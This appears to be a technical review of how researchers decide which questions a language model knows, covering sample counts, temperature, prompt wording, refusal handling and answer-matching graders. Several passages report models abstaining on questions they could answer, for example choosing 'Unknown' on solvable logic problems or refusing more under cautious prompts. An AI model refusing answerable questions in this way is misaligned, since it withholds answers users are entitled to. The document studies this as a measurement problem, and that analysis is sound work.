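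When a question is labeled known if at least one sampled answer is correct, adding samples in effect lowers the threshold. The expected accuracy at which a question has an even chance of being labeled known falls from 0.067 with ten samples to 0.004 with 160. If every sample must be correct, that accuracy rises from 0.933 to 0.996.

The any-success rule has no natural limit on the number of samples. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so with plain sampling and enough attempts the model would produce the right answer to any question. Restricting the choice of tokens prevents this. Gekhman and colleagues sampled from the 40 most likely tokens at each step, so their "Unknown" category depends on that cutoff as well as on the number of samples, which was 160.

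The label also depends on the sampling temperature, which is 0.5 here. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.01 at temperature 1 and a single wrong answer has the other 0.99. At temperature 0.5, the correct answer's probability falls to about 0.0001, and its chance of appearing in 160 samples falls from 80% to under 2%. If 99 wrong answers each had a probability of 0.01 instead, the temperature would make no difference. The rule is therefore most likely to miss a low-probability correct answer when the model strongly favors one wrong answer.

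Huang and colleagues calculate that when every sampled response is wrong, the 95% upper bound on expected accuracy is 31% after eight responses, about 17% after 16 and 5% after 64. When they varied the number of responses in training, the accuracy of their known/unknown boundary on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 78.4% with four responses to 84.2% with eight and 89.7% with 16.

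The trained model then answered 93.8% of questions with 16 responses, slightly fewer than the 95.8% it answered with four. This is surprising because extra responses can only move questions from unknown to known. But the method also sets rewards by comparing the responses in each group with one another, so changing the group size affects the rewards as well as the labels.

### When samples are not independent

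The binomial formula assumes that every sample has the same chance of being correct and that no sample affects another. Random draws from the same model, prompt and settings meet this assumption, but several common practices violate it.

Ten greedy answers to the same question provide roughly as much information as one, so ten correct ones are weak evidence that the expected accuracy is above 0.9. Although greedy decoding is supposed to remove chance, repeated answers sometimes differ, so a greedy label can still be noisy. *Knowing Is Not Telling* (2026) asked models yes-or-no knowledge questions three times each at temperature 0. Of the 396 combinations of model, language and question, only 331 (83.6%) produced the same answer each time. This share ranged from 98.0% for GPT in English to 71.7% for the least stable combination of model and language. Small numerical differences between runs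 are a likely cause, since they can easily change the answer when the two options are nearly tied.

If the recipe uses several prompts, samples that share a prompt are correlated. Gekhman and colleagues' 160 samples come in ten groups of 16, one for each set of exemplars. If the outcomes of two samples in the same group had a correlation of 0.3, the standard correction for clustered data would divide the sample size by 1 + 15 × 0.3 = 5.5. The 160 samples would then estimate expected accuracy about as precisely as 29 independent ones.

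Clustering also makes a rare success easier to miss. If one set of exemplars in ten gives the model a 10% chance of being right on each sample and the others give it none, the average accuracy is 1%. The chance of at least one success in 160 samples is then 57%, compared with 80% if the samples were independent.

If a quality check repeats the labeling with the same random seed and software, the two runs may agree perfectly because they drew the same answers, so their agreement can't be used to judge how stable the labels are.

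### Greedy labels against sampled labels

In *Decoding Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Fang and Tang (2025) asked seven models 3,000 questions from HaluEval, a dataset built to study hallucination. They asked each model every question seven times, once with greedy decoding and six times with sampling. Their framework, K-(CSA)², divides the questions into six categories.

The three known categories adapt SliCK's to these seven answers. In the first, all seven are correct. In the second, the greedy answer is correct but at least one sample is wrong. In the third, "weakly known", the greedy answer is wrong but at least one sample is correct. The other three categories contain questions for which none of the seven answers is correct, grouped by how often the model repeats the same mistake. Adding up the counts in the relevant categories gives the number of questions that would be labeled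 known under each of three rules.

| Model | All seven correct | Greedy answer correct | At least one of seven correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B | 6% | 13% | 19% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9% | 21% | 32% |
| Llama-3-8B | 15% | 24% | 32% |
| Llama-2-7B | 10% | 25% | 37% |
| Mistral-7B | 14% | 30% | 41% |
| GPT-4o mini | 21% | 30% | 39% |
| GPT-3.5 | 25% | 38% | 48% |

Between 6% and 12% of questions are weakly known, so a developer who relied on greedy decoding would mark them unknown even though a small set of samples contained the right answer. Requiring only one of the same seven answers to be correct, instead of all seven, changes the label of between 13% and 27% of questions from unknown to known. The rule can also change which model appears to know more. Llama-3-8B ranks above Llama-2-7B if all seven answers must be correct, but below it if one is enough.

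When a model's expected accuracy on a question is 0.1, six samples contain a correct answer only 47% of the time, so taking more samples would probably increase the share of questions labeled weakly known. Fang and Tang acknowledge that both the number of samples and the temperature could affect their categories. They also sampled some models at temperature 0.5 and others at 1, which makes comparisons between those groups less reliable.

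The gap between greedy and sampled labels also varies with the type of question. In Gekhman and colleagues' training data, greedy decoding never gave the right answer but sampling sometimes did for about 7% of questions about which country something is in, and for about 25% of questions about a person's education or a musician's record label. Changing the decoding method would therefore relabel questions on some subjects far more than on others, and a model trained on the labels could learn to refuse questions based on their subject.

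### Experiments that vary the decoding settings

The closest test of how temperature affects factual recall is in *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, by Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025). For each combination of five models and three question sets, including TriviaQA, they selected 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly at temperature 0. They sampled ten answers to each question at temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0. Accuracy fell as temperature rose for every model and question set, and the 3- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models lost more than 60% of their accuracy in some cases.

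Accuracy could only stay the same or fall in this experiment, because the researchers chose only questions with a correct greedy answer. This leaves out the second case in the softmax example, where the correct answer ranks second and sampling can still produce it. The experiment does show that the losses are large and differ between models.

Fastowski and colleagues also record a "breaking temperature" for each question, the lowest temperature at which fewer than half of the ten answers are correct. The spread of the token probabilities at temperature 0 predicts it only loosely, with a correlation of about −0.48 for most models and −0.24 for GPT-4o-mini. Some of the mismatch may be sampling noise, since a question with a steady accuracy of 0.7 would fall below half by chance at one or more of the first five temperatures about 22% of the time.

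Some researchers describe temperature 1 as showing the model's true knowledge, since it leaves the probabilities unadjusted. Labeling at that temperature is reasonable for studying the model itself, but a developer who wants to know how often users will see wrong answers has more reason to label at the temperature used in deployment.

A later experiment appears to contradict the large losses. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared temperatures 0 and 1 on 1,094 questions about obscure knowledge, using four recent open models and keeping every other setting fixed. The share of questions with complete recall changed by at most 0.46 percentage points. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, it fell from 16.00% (175 questions) at temperature 1 to 15.81% (173 questions) at temperature 0.

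This is good evidence that average accuracy barely depends on temperature in this range for those models. It is much weaker evidence about labels, because gains and losses cancel in the average. The totals would be the same whether two questions became wrong or 100 became wrong and 98 became right. The comparison used McNemar's test, which checks whether changes in one direction outnumber changes in the other, so it would not detect many changes split evenly between the two directions. Anyone reusing these results for labeling would need to count the questions whose outcome changed.

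Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) compared labels in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*. They took TriviaQA and SimpleQA questions that a model answered wrongly and asked them again with different wording, instructions and decoding settings. If any attempt gives the correct answer, they call the error a semantic illusion. If none does and the model never expresses uncertainty, they call it a confabulation. This applies the any-success rule to first-attempt errors.

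One test compared greedy decoding with four sampling settings, which combined temperatures of 0.2 and 0.7 with top-p values of 0.80 and 0.95. For Llama 3.1 8B, the text of the responses matched across settings only 34% of the time, but the labels agreed 85% of the time, so temperature evidently changes mostly wording. Still, about one label in seven depended on the setting, even though the test favored stability by keeping the temperature to at most 0.7 and using 30 versions of each question. Labels made from one prompt at temperature 1 could easily vary more.

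Kim and colleagues also point out that adding attempts can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, so they treat the confabulation rate as an upper bound on what the model cannot access. The labels settled sooner than one might expect from the any-success formula. With about ten variants, they agreed with the labels from the full set at a Cohen's kappa of roughly 0.8, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

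Results from other kinds of task suggest that sensitivity to decoding depends on the model. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) raised the temperature from 0.7 to 1.3 for thirteen models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Accuracy fell by 17 to 38 percentage points for six models and by at most 10 for the other seven. Truncation methods, which discard unlikely tokens as top-p does, improved the six models' accuracy at 1.3 but made no difference to the other seven at 0.7 or 1.0. On reasoning benchmarks, *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that accuracy varied by up to 15% across temperatures from 0 to 1 and by up to 8% across top-p values.

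Temperature 0 is not always the best setting either. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), 40% of the tested combinations were most accurate at a temperature above 0, although the typical difference was only about two percentage points. Those models read their answers in supplied documents, so the result is weak evidence about recall from memory. A setting that is harmless for one model may badly distort the labels for another, so this group of studies supports trying a few hundred questions at two or three temperatures before choosing one for labeling.

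### The cost of more samples

SliCK needs 170 generations per question, 17 times as many as a ten-sample recipe. Gekhman and colleagues studied one model, and they list this amount of computation among the reasons the study would be hard to repeat on several. Ni and colleagues generated 21 answers to each of 567,647 training questions, or about 12 million answers for each of three models. Every answer also needs grading, which takes almost no computation with string matching but another model call with an LLM judge.

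Each additional sample narrows the uncertain band less than the one before. Going from ten samples to 160 takes sixteen times as much compute and narrows the band to a quarter of its width. The extra samples don't correct for a badly chosen temperature, which can be changed without extra compute.

Developers can skip some of the sampling without changing any label. Under the seven-of-ten rule, they can stop as soon as seven answers are correct or four are wrong, so a question the model never gets right takes four samples. Under the any-success rule, they can stop at the first correct answer. A question with an expected accuracy of 0.5 then takes two samples on average, though one the model never answers correctly still takes all 160. But the share of correct answers at the stopping point is a biased estimate of expected accuracy, so stopping early suits developers who need only the label.

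Developers who also want the estimate can draw more samples for questions whose labels are unstable. They might draw ten answers to every question, then 30 more whenever between four and nine of the first ten are correct. With a threshold of 0.7, a question that the model answers correctly with probability 0.7 would get the extra samples 96% of the time. If three questions in ten qualified, the average would be 19 samples per question, compared with 40 if every question got the extra samples.

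## How prompt wording and exemplars change the label

Drawing more samples with the same prompt cannot show how much the prompt affects the label, because every sample shares that prompt. If a set of exemplars makes the model favor Belmopan as the capital of Toledo District, that bias affects every sample, no matter how many are drawn.

### Variation within and between prompts

Suppose a developer wants to know the model's expected accuracy on a question averaged over many reasonable prompts. Call the accuracy under one prompt *a*. Answers to the same prompt differ by chance, and the variance of a single graded answer is *a*(1 − *a*). Let *W* be the average of this variance over prompts. The accuracy *a* also differs from prompt to prompt, and *B* is the variance of those differences. With *m* randomly chosen prompts and *s* samples from each, the variance of the measured share correct is

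*B*/*m* + *W*/(*ms*).

Taking more samples per prompt shrinks only the second term. To shrink the first, the developer needs more prompts.

For the Toledo question, three quarters of the possible exemplar sets might lead the model to answer Punta Gorda 90% of the time, and the other quarter only 10% of the time. The average accuracy is 0.7, so the correct label at a threshold of 0.5 is "known". *B* is 0.75 × 0.2² + 0.25 × 0.6² = 0.12, and *W* is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

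| Samples | Variance of share correct | Standard deviation | Chance of a wrong "unknown" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten from one prompt | 0.12 + 0.009 = 0.129 | 0.36 | 25% |
| 1,000 from one prompt | 0.12 + 0.0001 = 0.120 | 0.35 | 25% |
| One from each of ten prompts | 0.012 + 0.009 = 0.021 | 0.14 | 5% |
| 16 from each of ten prompts | 0.012 + 0.0006 = 0.013 | 0.11 | 5% |

Ten samples take about the same compute however the developer divides them among prompts, but using ten prompts instead of one cuts the error rate from 25% to 5%. The single-prompt labels would still look more reliable in a repeat test, because relabeling with the same prompt would change the label less than 1% of the time, compared with about 9% when relabeling with ten new prompts.

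Drawing one sample per prompt gives the most precise estimate for a given number of samples, but it doesn't let the developer measure *B*. For that, the developer needs at least two samples from each of several prompts, to compare agreement within a prompt to agreement between prompts.

Differences between prompts count as error only if the label is supposed to hold across prompts. If a quiz app always uses the same template, the developer cares about accuracy under that template, and *B* is irrelevant.

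### What happens with fewer exemplar sets

Gekhman and colleagues drew their ten sets of four exemplars separately for each relation, or type of fact, such as a person's occupation. In one of their prompts, the exemplars are a film director, an actor, a philosopher and a politician, and the question is what kind of work Ron Konopka, a geneticist, does. All four exemplars are legitimate, but they could make a career in the arts or public life seem more likely than one in science. Questions about a relation share its ten sets, so an unhelpful set can lower the measured accuracy on all those questions.

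To check whether they needed ten sets, the researchers labeled their test questions using fewer and measured a fine-tuned model's accuracy on the questions labeled unknown. With fewer sets, it answered more of them correctly. The fine-tuning data shared no subjects or answers with the test questions, so the model could not have learned these facts from it. A correct answer was therefore either a guess or a fact the model already knew, in which case the "unknown" label was wrong. With all ten sets, accuracy on the unknown questions was at most 3.2% in all five training mixes they compared.

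This test doesn't separate the effect of prompt variety from the effect of the number of answers. Each exemplar set contributes 17 answers, so using five sets instead of ten cuts the total from 170 to 85. Under the any-success rule, fewer answers mean more "unknown" labels even if the exemplars make no difference. A cleaner test would vary the number of sets while keeping the total at 170 answers.

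Gekhman and colleagues also tried a method that uses a single prompt to show the model the reference answer and ask whether it is true. When the two methods labeled a similar share of questions unknown, the fine-tuned model did much better on the questions the single-prompt method had labeled unknown than on those the other method had labeled unknown. They describe this comparison as preliminary, but it suggests that the single prompt missed facts the model could recall.

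### Examples in place of instructions

Another way to deal with prompt wording is to remove it, as Wu, Khan and colleagues (2025) do in *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs*. Their zero-prompt latent knowledge estimator gives the model a list of paired examples and no instructions. To find out whether the model knows Einstein's birth year, they might enter "Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein" and check whether it continues with 1879. The model has to work out from the pairs what kind of fact should come next.

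One reason to avoid wording is that it can give away part of the answer. Wu and colleagues point to an earlier study in which "is elected" worked better than "has the position of" for questions about which office someone held. "Is elected" rules out unelected positions such as professor. A developer who picks the best-performing wording may therefore label a question as known because the prompt helped the model guess.

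Without instructions, the model needs more examples. Llama2-7B gave the wrong birth year for the physicist Peter Grünberg after one example, but the right one, 1939, after four. On 900 questions about Nobel laureates' birth years, accuracy rose and varied less between random selections of examples as the researchers added more, and they settled on 50. More accurate models needed fewer examples, so a short list would understate the knowledge of weaker models more than that of stronger ones.

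Wu and colleagues also tested bad examples. In a list of 200 laureates and birth years, they replaced 40 entries with invented people, whom the model could not know. This barely affected the probability that Mistral-7B gave to the correct years for nearby entries. When they instead gave 40 real laureates the wrong years, that probability fell sharply. Both results held whether the replacements were scattered through the list or placed in one block. For this method, it therefore matters more that the examples are correct than that the model knows them.

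Exemplars may matter less when the prompt also includes the question. In one demonstration, Llama2-7B still correctly gave 1939 as Grünberg's birth year after two sentences with incorrect birth years for other laureates. The phrase "was born in" already indicated which fact to supply, so the exemplars mainly showed the form of the answer.

Across 12 relations and four open models, the zero-prompt method extracted 61% of the tested facts, compared with 45% for prompts written by people and 32% for prompts found by automatic search. Many questions labeled unknown with an ordinary prompt would therefore be labeled known with the zero-prompt method's long list of examples.

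### When the prompt allows "I don't know"

A prompt that allows the model to abstain can also change the label, because the model may decline a question that it would have answered correctly if required to answer.

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three models 1,000 formal-logic problems, each asking whether a conclusion was true or false given some premises. The models answered first with only those two options and then with "Unknown" as a third. Adding "Unknown" lowered accuracy by 19.8 percentage points on average, and the models chose it 34.5% of the time, although every problem had a definite answer.

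Ling and colleagues then removed the third option from the problems on which the models had abstained, and the models got about 66% of them right. They conclude that the models had abstained on problems they could solve, but random guessing alone would get 50% right. If the models solved a share *x* and guessed the rest, then *x* + (1 − *x*)/2 = 0.66, which gives *x* = 0.32. On that assumption, about a third of the abstentions were on problems the models could solve.

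Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Cerulean" had nearly the same effect, so the models seem to treat almost any third option as a way to avoid answering. Repeated sampling would not reveal this effect. When the researchers asked three more times, the models abstained every time on 66.1% of these problems, compared with the 8.2% expected if abstentions were independent. This rules out random noise as the cause, but not genuine uncertainty, which would also persist.

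Logic problems are an imperfect guide to factual recall. On MedQA and MMLU, two knowledge-heavy multiple-choice tests, the same models chose "Unknown" at most 2.5% of the time. But the effect can be large for other models and harder facts. In *PROOF*, Chetvergov, Solovev and colleagues (2026) gave 18 open models multiple-choice questions drawn from Wikidata, always with "I don't know" as an option. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct chose it so often that its accuracy was 6.6%, below the 8.6% expected from random choice. Labels made this way would be very weak evidence of which facts the model has learned.

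### Asking refused questions again

Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, use a two-pass method that separates refusing from not knowing. In the first pass, the model can answer or return "UNANSWERED". In the second, they ask only the refused questions again, with a prompt that tells the model always to answer. If it still refuses, they count the response as incorrect.

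One study tested 16 models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and varied how strongly the first prompt encouraged caution. Each prompt contained ten examples, and the answer given was "UNANSWERED" in none, one, four or six of them. For five of the models, between the prompts that produced the fewest and the most refusals, the refusal rate rose on average by 98% of its mean, and the share of questions answered correctly fell by 80% of its mean. A cautious prompt would therefore produce many more "unknown" labels, even though the model had learned the same facts.

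When a model answered the same question under two prompts, its answers were both right or both wrong more than 90% of the time. Pan and colleagues take this as evidence that the prompts mainly change whether a model answers. The evidence is weaker for models that are usually wrong. Gemma-3-12B got about 6% of its attempted questions right, and two unrelated sets of answers with that accuracy would match in correctness 89% of the time by chance.

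Pan and colleagues also use the second pass to estimate the rank correlation between a model's probability of refusing a question and its probability of answering wrongly when it has to answer. Each question provides only one refusal decision and one graded answer, so they infer the correlation by assuming that both depend on hidden scores with a joint normal distribution. On SimpleQA, the correlation ranged from 0.12 to 0.52, where 1 would mean that the model was always more likely to refuse the questions it was more likely to get wrong. A refusal is therefore only a weak or moderate sign that the model lacks the answer.

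The label can depend on how refusals are handled. Suppose that ten samples from a prompt that allows refusals contain three correct answers, one wrong answer and six refusals, and that the model gets three of those six right when it has to answer.

| Treatment of refusals | Share correct | Label at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 3/10 = 0.30 | Unknown |
| Leave them out | 3/4 = 0.75 | Known |
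| Ask again and require an answer | 6/10 = 0.60 | Known |

Counting refusals as wrong builds the model's existing tendency to refuse into the labels, and abstention training then reinforces it. If refusals are left out, the label depends only on the attempts where the model answered, which may be unusually accurate, and a question that gets only refusals has no label. Calderon and colleagues leave out responses that don't attempt an answer and those that are partly correct, but together these made up less than 5% of responses because the prompts asked only for an answer.

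During labeling, a refusal should count as a missing answer, not a wrong one. The developer should remove any permission to abstain from the prompt before sampling, and ask again if the model still refuses. If it gives no answer the second time, the developer can reasonably count the response as incorrect, because there is no evidence that the model can supply the fact. Requiring an answer encourages guessing, but a guess is much less likely to be right on an open question about a name or date than on a true-or-false question.

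### Answer format, templates and reasoning

Even neutral changes to the instructions can greatly change accuracy. Chetvergov and colleagues worded the prompt for each question in seven neutral ways, including concise, conversational and official versions, while keeping the question, options and correct answer the same. The concise version lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by 26.5 percentage points but raised that of Granite-3.3-8B-Instruct by 14.8. No single wording is therefore a safe choice for every model. In the same study, changes to the random seed, temperature and other sampling settings changed accuracy by at most 15.7 points.

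These are the most extreme results from many comparisons, but each uses 16,637 questions, so sampling error cannot explain them. They could still understate how many labels would change, because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. *Know2Guess* (2026), a benchmark for measuring what models know, addresses this by keeping one standard prompt and comparing the result for each question under compact, heavily punctuated and forced-answer versions.

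The form of the answer also affects the label. When Wu and colleagues had models rank 100 candidate answers instead of writing their own, accuracy with the human-written prompts rose from 0.45 to 0.71. The zero-prompt method's lead shrank from 16 points to 7, so much of its advantage probably came from getting the model to answer in the expected form. Ranking may also raise accuracy because recognition is easier than recall. Calderon and colleagues found that reversing the direction of a question made models worse at answering it, but no worse at picking the answer from a list. Multiple-choice labels can therefore mark a question as known when the model could not answer it in its own words.

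A chat template marks which text comes from the user and where the model's reply should begin. The zero-prompt method supplies only pairs of names and facts, so a chat model gets no signal that someone is asking a question. Wu and colleagues found that chat-tuned models nearly always scored lower with this method than the base models they came from. They interpret this as a loss of extractable knowledge, but the unfamiliar format could also explain the lower scores. Testing the chat models with and without their usual template would help separate the two explanations.

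*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) shows that the question template can strongly affect how often some models answer from memory when the text in the prompt conflicts with what they have memorized. Under a standard question-and-answer template, a 14-billion-parameter model never did so and a 32-billion-parameter model did so 2% of the time. Under another template, both did so about 95% of the time. Labeling prompts don't normally contain conflicting text, so the template may affect ordinary recall much less.

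Reasoning before answering can also change a question's label from unknown to known. Calderon and colleagues found that the facts models recovered by reasoning were disproportionately obscure or asked about in reverse. Pan and colleagues saw almost no benefit for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA, where it answered 4% of questions correctly with thinking mode on and 3% with it off. But they prompted the model to "reason through" the question in both modes, so the comparison may understate the effect of reasoning.

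If a developer labels questions with reasoning turned on and then deploys the model with it turned off, some questions will be labeled "known" only because the model could reason before answering. Training on those labels would push the model to give answers that it cannot reliably recall directly. If the developer instead labels with reasoning off and deploys with it on, training would teach the model to refuse questions that it could have answered by reasoning.

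### Does one successful prompt show knowledge?

Suppose the model names Punta Gorda after a list of 50 districts and capitals but says Belmopan when a user asks in an ordinary sentence. SliCK would label the question known, but Calderon and colleagues' stricter definition would not. Wu and colleagues suggest that the two prompts test different things. If a model continues "France Paris; Spain Madrid; Germany" with "Berlin", it has connected Germany to Berlin by the same relation as the other pairs, but it has not shown that it connects this relation with the word "capital". Wu and colleagues say it is hard to decide in general which kind of knowing is better, and that neither guarantees that the model can use the fact elsewhere, for example to say where the German parliament meets.

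The argument for using the deployment prompt is that a label should predict what users will see. A correct answer that depends on 50 carefully chosen examples is little help to a user who asks one plain question. Chetvergov and colleagues similarly evaluate a model together with its recorded prompt and decoding settings, and they treat a correct choice as evidence about that combination only.

Abstention training changes the model, so its behavior before training doesn't fully show what it can learn to do. After Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned their model on MaybeKnown questions, it correctly answered 69.9% of the MaybeKnown test questions from a plain instruction with no exemplars, compared with 60.1% after fine-tuning on HighlyKnown questions. Fine-tuning can therefore make knowledge that appears only under some prompts easier to elicit, and training the model to refuse those questions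 would lose that gain.

For abstention training, the deployment prompt is a better basis for labels than other prompts, provided that the developer removes permission to abstain and varies the wording as real users would. Other prompts are still useful for checking the questions labeled unknown. If the model answers such a question correctly when the prompt includes a long list of examples, the developer has a reason to try a better prompt or more training before teaching the model to refuse.

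## Errors from answer-matching rules

String-matching rules can grade millions of answers at almost no cost, and developers still use them to decide which answers are correct. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) grades HotpotQA, a set of questions that need several facts, by exact match, although it uses an LLM judge for TriviaQA and SimpleQA. A matching rule always gives the same text the same grade, so running it again never exposes a mistake.

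### How the rules compare answers

Most rules start by normalizing the response and the reference answer. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) converts both to lowercase, removes articles and collapses repeated spaces. Many implementations also strip punctuation. Exact match then accepts the response only if the two strings are identical. Some datasets list several acceptable references, called aliases, and matching any one of them is enough.

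Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Precision is the share of the response's words that appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the response. The score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If a question has several reference answers, the highest score counts. To turn the score into a grade, the developer must choose a cutoff, such as 0.3 or 0.5.

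Lexical matching checks whether the response contains a reference answer. Careful implementations compare whole words, because a plain text search would find "Niger" inside "Nigeria".

The table applies the three rules to seven responses, with punctuation removed. The date and footballer examples come from Wang, Cheng and colleagues' *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023), the painters from Tran, and the diagnosis from *PoTRE* (2026).

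| Reference | Response | Correct? | Exact match | Token F1 | Lexical matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punta Gorda | The capital of Toledo District is Punta Gorda. | Yes | Rejects | 0.44 | Accepts |
| Punta Gorda | Punta Arenas | No | Rejects | 0.50 | Rejects |
| 8 September 2010 | September 8, 2010 | Yes | Rejects | 1.00 | Rejects |
| Lionel Messi | Leo Messi | Yes | Rejects | 0.50 | Rejects |
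| Edward Hopper | Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper | No | Rejects | 0.57 | Accepts |
| Fungal infection | Aspergillosis | Yes, but finer | Rejects | 0 | Rejects |
| Hubbard County | Minnesota | Yes, but coarser | Rejects | 0 | Rejects |

No F1 cutoff can grade both of the first two rows correctly. The right answer scores 0.44 because only two of its seven words are in the reference, while the wrong answer, Punta Arenas, a city in Chile, scores 0.50 because one of its two words is. In *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2025) also warn about false answers that overlap heavily with the reference. They got substantially better results training a search agent when they replaced the token F1 reward with an LLM judge.

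Lexical matching can accept a wrong response that contains the correct name, because it ignores what the response says about that name. It also accepts responses that give the correct answer but add a false claim, which *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (2026) classifies as "overinclusive-invalid".

Adding aliases to the reference answers prevents some correct responses from being rejected. Adding "Leo Messi" would correct the error in the fourth row, and *Return of EM* (2024) expands the reference answers in this way before applying lexical matching. But a short alias can cause the rule to accept wrong answers. If the list included "Messi", the rule would also accept "Messi's teammate Ángel Di María". Tran's rule accepts a response if it contains a reference answer or is contained in one, so it accepts "Messi" without an alias, but it also accepts "Edward" for Edward Hopper.

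A list of accepted aliases does not define how specific an answer has to be. Wang and colleagues' data includes a question about where the greasers live in the novel *The Outsiders*, with the reference answer "Tulsa, Oklahoma". GPT-3.5 replied that they live in a poor part of town called the East Side, and the human annotators marked this incorrect. The reply is true of the novel but gives a different level of detail. A developer needs a policy for such cases before counting the grader's errors.

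### From rejected answers to sensitivity

Gekhman and colleagues checked 100 answers that exact match had rejected, half from greedy decoding and half from sampling at temperature 0.5, and found that ten were right. This check is still the best direct evidence on exact match in a labeling recipe.

Calculating sensitivity from that 10% also requires the share of answers that exact match accepts. Suppose it accepts 60% of all answers and, as Gekhman and colleagues assume, every accepted answer is correct. It rejects the other 40%, and 10% of those, or 4% of all answers, are correct. Sensitivity is then 60 / (60 + 4), or about 94%.

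If exact match accepted 30% of the answers and the same tenth of its rejections were mistakes, sensitivity would be 30 / (30 + 7), or 81%. If it accepted 10%, sensitivity would be 53%. The published category counts imply that exact match accepted between 26% and 47% of the greedy answers in the training data. If the 10% error figure applies to those answers, sensitivity was between 78% and 90%.

A sample of 100 also gives an imprecise estimate. Ten mistakes in 100 are compatible with a true mistake rate of about 5% to 18%, which puts the 94% in the first example between 89% and 97%.

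### What 90% agreement means

Cheng and colleagues justify lexical matching by citing Wang and colleagues, who found that it agreed with human graders on about 90% of TriviaQA answers and a little over 80% of answers to Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches.

Agreement mixes two kinds of error, but Wang and colleagues published enough to separate them. Human graders judged 78.4% of GPT-3.5's TriviaQA answers correct, lexical matching accepted 71.0%, and the two agreed on 92.3%. They therefore disagreed on 7.7% of the answers. False rejections must exceed false acceptances by 78.4 − 71.0 = 7.4 points, so about 7.55% of the answers were false rejections and 0.15% were false acceptances. Dividing by the share of correct answers gives a sensitivity of (78.4 − 7.55) / 78.4, or 90%. The false-acceptance rate, which is 1 − specificity, is 0.15 / 21.6, or just under 1%. The same calculation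 for all four chat or completion models gives:

| Model | TriviaQA: sensitivity | TriviaQA: false acceptance | Natural Questions: sensitivity | Natural Questions: false acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 90% | 1% | 77% | 1% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 91% | 0% | 76% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 91% | 4% | 78% | 1% |
| Bing Chat | 90% | 11% | 80% | 8% |

The false-acceptance rates are rough because each comes from a small difference between rounded numbers. The paper also gives a second set of human scores, but some of these are arithmetically impossible given the paper's agreement rates, so the table uses the other set, which is consistent with those rates.

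For three of the four models, nearly all of the errors on TriviaQA are false rejections. Bing Chat is the exception, possibly because the large amount of extra information in its answers makes a reference name more likely to appear in a wrong response. For GPT-3.5, a correct answer was more than ten times as likely to be misgraded as an incorrect one, an imbalance that a developer could not see from a figure such as "90% agreement" alone.

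These figures probably overstate the accuracy of lexical matching. Before grading, Wang and colleagues removed questions whose answers change over time or whose references were evidently wrong, which cut Natural Questions from 3,610 questions to 3,020 and TriviaQA from 2,000 to 1,938. Cheng and colleagues, however, labeled all 3,610 Natural Questions items. Wang and colleagues also graded against some references that contained factual errors, so both the human graders and the matching rule could mark a true answer wrong.

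### From expected accuracy to measured accuracy

Grader errors change the share of answers that count as correct. Recall the formula for the long-run share, where *p* is the model's expected accuracy:

measured accuracy = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity).

If the grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99, a question with an expected accuracy of 0.7 has a measured accuracy of 0.63 + 0.003 = 0.633. Measured accuracy is 0.90 for a question the model always gets right and 0.01 for one it never gets right. False negatives and false positives cancel at an expected accuracy of about 0.09. Above that, the grader understates the model's accuracy.

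The errors therefore raise the accuracy a question needs to meet the threshold. For a question to reach a measured accuracy of 0.7 in the long run, its expected accuracy must be at least (0.7 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01), or 0.78. With a sensitivity of 0.77, as for GPT-3.5 on Natural Questions, it must be at least 0.91. At that sensitivity, even a question that the model always answers correctly would have a long-run measured accuracy of 0.77, which is below a threshold of 0.8.

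### How the labeling rule magnifies errors

A labeling rule can turn a small grading error into a large labeling error. Suppose a rule labels a question known only if the grader accepts all ten of the model's answers, and the grader has a sensitivity of 94%. If each correct answer has an independent 6% chance of rejection, a question that the model answers correctly every time passes with probability 0.94<sup>10</sup>, or 54%. The rule would label that question unknown 46% of the time.

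The any-success rule magnifies the opposite error. If the model never gives the right answer but the grader accepts 1% of wrong answers, the probability that at least one of 170 answers passes is 1 − 0.99<sup>170</sup>, or 82%. The next table gives the chance that each of the two kinds of question is labeled "known", still assuming independent errors.

| Labeling rule | Always right, sensitivity 94% | Always right, sensitivity 90% | Never right, 1% false acceptance |
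|---|---|---|---|
| All ten correct | 54% | 35% | Almost 0% |
| At least seven of ten | 99.8% | 98.7% | Almost 0% |
| At least one of ten | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 10% |
| At least one of 170 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 82% |

The seven-of-ten rule tolerates both kinds of grading error, because no single grade decides the label. The any-success rule tolerates rejected correct answers but is very sensitive to accepted wrong ones, and the all-ten rule does the reverse, so the choice of grader should depend on the rule. Gekhman and colleagues sensibly combine the any-success rule with exact match, which rejects many correct answers but accepts almost no wrong ones. Cheng and colleagues combine the all-ten rule with lexical matching, which on TriviaQA errs mainly by rejecting correct answers, the error that the all-ten rule magnifies.

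### When every sample fails together

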